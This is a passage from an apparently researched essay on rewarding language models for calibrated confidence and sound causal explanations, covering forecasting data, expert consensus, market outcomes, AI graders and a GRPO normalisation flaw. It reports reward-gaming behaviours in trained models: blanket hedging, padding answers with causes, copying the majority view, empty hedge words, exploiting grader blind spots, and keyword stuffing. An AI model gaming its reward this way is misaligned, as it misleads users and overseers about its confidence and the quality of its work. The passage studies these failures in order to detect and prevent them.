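A developer could use the same design for causes by asking a model on several dates in 2025 why the Iberian blackout happened, then scoring each answer against the final report. Training examples would be scarce, because investigators publish far fewer reports on causes than the roughly 50,000 forecasting questions that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated from news articles. Training on forecasts alone would teach a model to find signs of what will happen, which may not be causes. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm without causing it. A model trained only on accident reports might learn that every event has a cause that an official inquiry can find.

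**Graded expert consensus** covers wars and political crises. Suppose 70 of 100 historians accept an explanation and the developer applies a Brier penalty to the model's confidence for each historian's verdict. The total penalty is lowest when the model states 70%, the share of historians who agree rather than the chance that they are right. The model would also learn to discount new evidence until most specialists accept it. Requiring a verdict adds another error, because historians who are unsure must still choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" and not penalising raters who use it.

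Live market predictions, like those in Koijen and Levy's test, quickly give thousands of results that the model can't have memorised. Training on these results would teach the model which news precedes a price move, whether or not investors acted on that news.

Market outcomes also depend partly on chance, which can expose a fault in GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments. GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The standard version also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's estimates vary slightly around 80%. These variations change the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so the cases where the event doesn't happen count too little. By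 Ye and colleagues' formula, the model then does best by moving towards 94%, and once it gets there, towards 98%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this in practice. Models trained with standard GRPO gave the highest available probability to any outcome that was more likely than not, and the lowest to all others. Leaving out the division fixed the problem.

**Written principles applied by an AI grader** work for any question, even one that nobody will ever settle. The grader can check whether an answer names its evidence or mentions a well-supported rival explanation. But it has to interpret any vague words in the principles before it can decide. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model grading for "political bias" has to adopt one reading of a contested idea, and the model in training would then learn that reading as if it were the only one.

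The model may also learn to exploit whatever the grader overlooks. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained on such grades to write stories became more repetitive and inserted stray non-English text.

The most defensible mix would use events whose outcomes later became known to train the model's probabilities, and written principles only for things the grader can check against the supplied evidence. Expert grades fit best where historians can say which facts they dispute. Market predictions could train a model to read company news, but their results shouldn't be treated as settling what caused an event.

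### How training goes wrong

| Bad habit | Reward that encourages it | How a test would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging everything | Confident mistakes cost far more than confident right answers earn | Settled events get as many hedges as disputed ones, and most probabilities sit near the model's average accuracy |
| Listing many causes to be safe | Each cause found earns a point and extra ones cost nothing | The answer includes weak causes that the tester planted in the evidence |
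| Copying the majority view | Graders compare answers with the consensus | The probability hardly moves when the tester adds a strong invented document against the consensus |
| Using hedging phrases without judgement | A grader gives credit for words such as "may" | The wording stays the same when the tester removes the main evidence |

*CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites people's video searches. The model learned to add clauses naming several things the person might have meant, because the scoring system favoured matching keywords. An assistant could similarly learn to name tariffs, interest rates and oil prices after every market fall.

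In the third stage, Liu and Wang prevent padding by subtracting 0.6 points per claim, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This threshold is sensible for facts in a biography but too strict for causes, since a model would learn to leave out a cause that had an even chance of having contributed. A smaller penalty would keep such causes but let in more padding.

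A test that measures only calibration error can miss constant hedging. This happened to some extent in Liu and Wang's biography test. The untrained model had a lower calibration error than the trained one, mainly because it gave low confidence to everything and was often wrong. A test must also measure whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones.

An increase in hedging phrases is even easier to mistake for progress. Training with Salimi and colleagues' combined reward raised the model's score for uncertainty words from 0.87 to 1.37, which they take as a sign that the model was acknowledging doubt. But the score measures how often such words appear, not whether they are in the right places. The researchers avoided using it as a reward partly because a model could raise it just by hedging more.

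### Prompting and retrieval

A developer who can't retrain a model can ask it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiment with a model trained only for right answers, this lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar questions. Training with a confidence reward lowered the error much more, even when the trained model skipped the analysis. Prompting can also reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tested an earlier metacognitive prompt on Qwen3-8B, the model's stated confidence moved closer to its internal confidence, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 51%.

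Asking for several explanations improves variety more than accuracy. When Puri and colleagues asked models trained on single answers to list three diagnoses, the diagnoses nearly always differed, but only 49% to 67% were correct, depending on the training. Models trained to make lists reached 77% to 79%.

Ye and colleagues separate errors caused by missing evidence from errors in estimating from the evidence at hand. Retrieval directly addresses only the missing evidence. A model with every public document about the Iberian blackout could still state 95% confidence where the documents justified 60%. More searching can increase this overconfidence if the extra pages repeat one agency report.

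Software can correct some of the remaining error. If a developer finds that a model's claims with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time for accidents whose causes are settled, a program can replace 90% with 70% before the user sees it. Developers would have to check the correction again for each new model. It might not work at all for market falls, because too few of them have settled causes to check it against.
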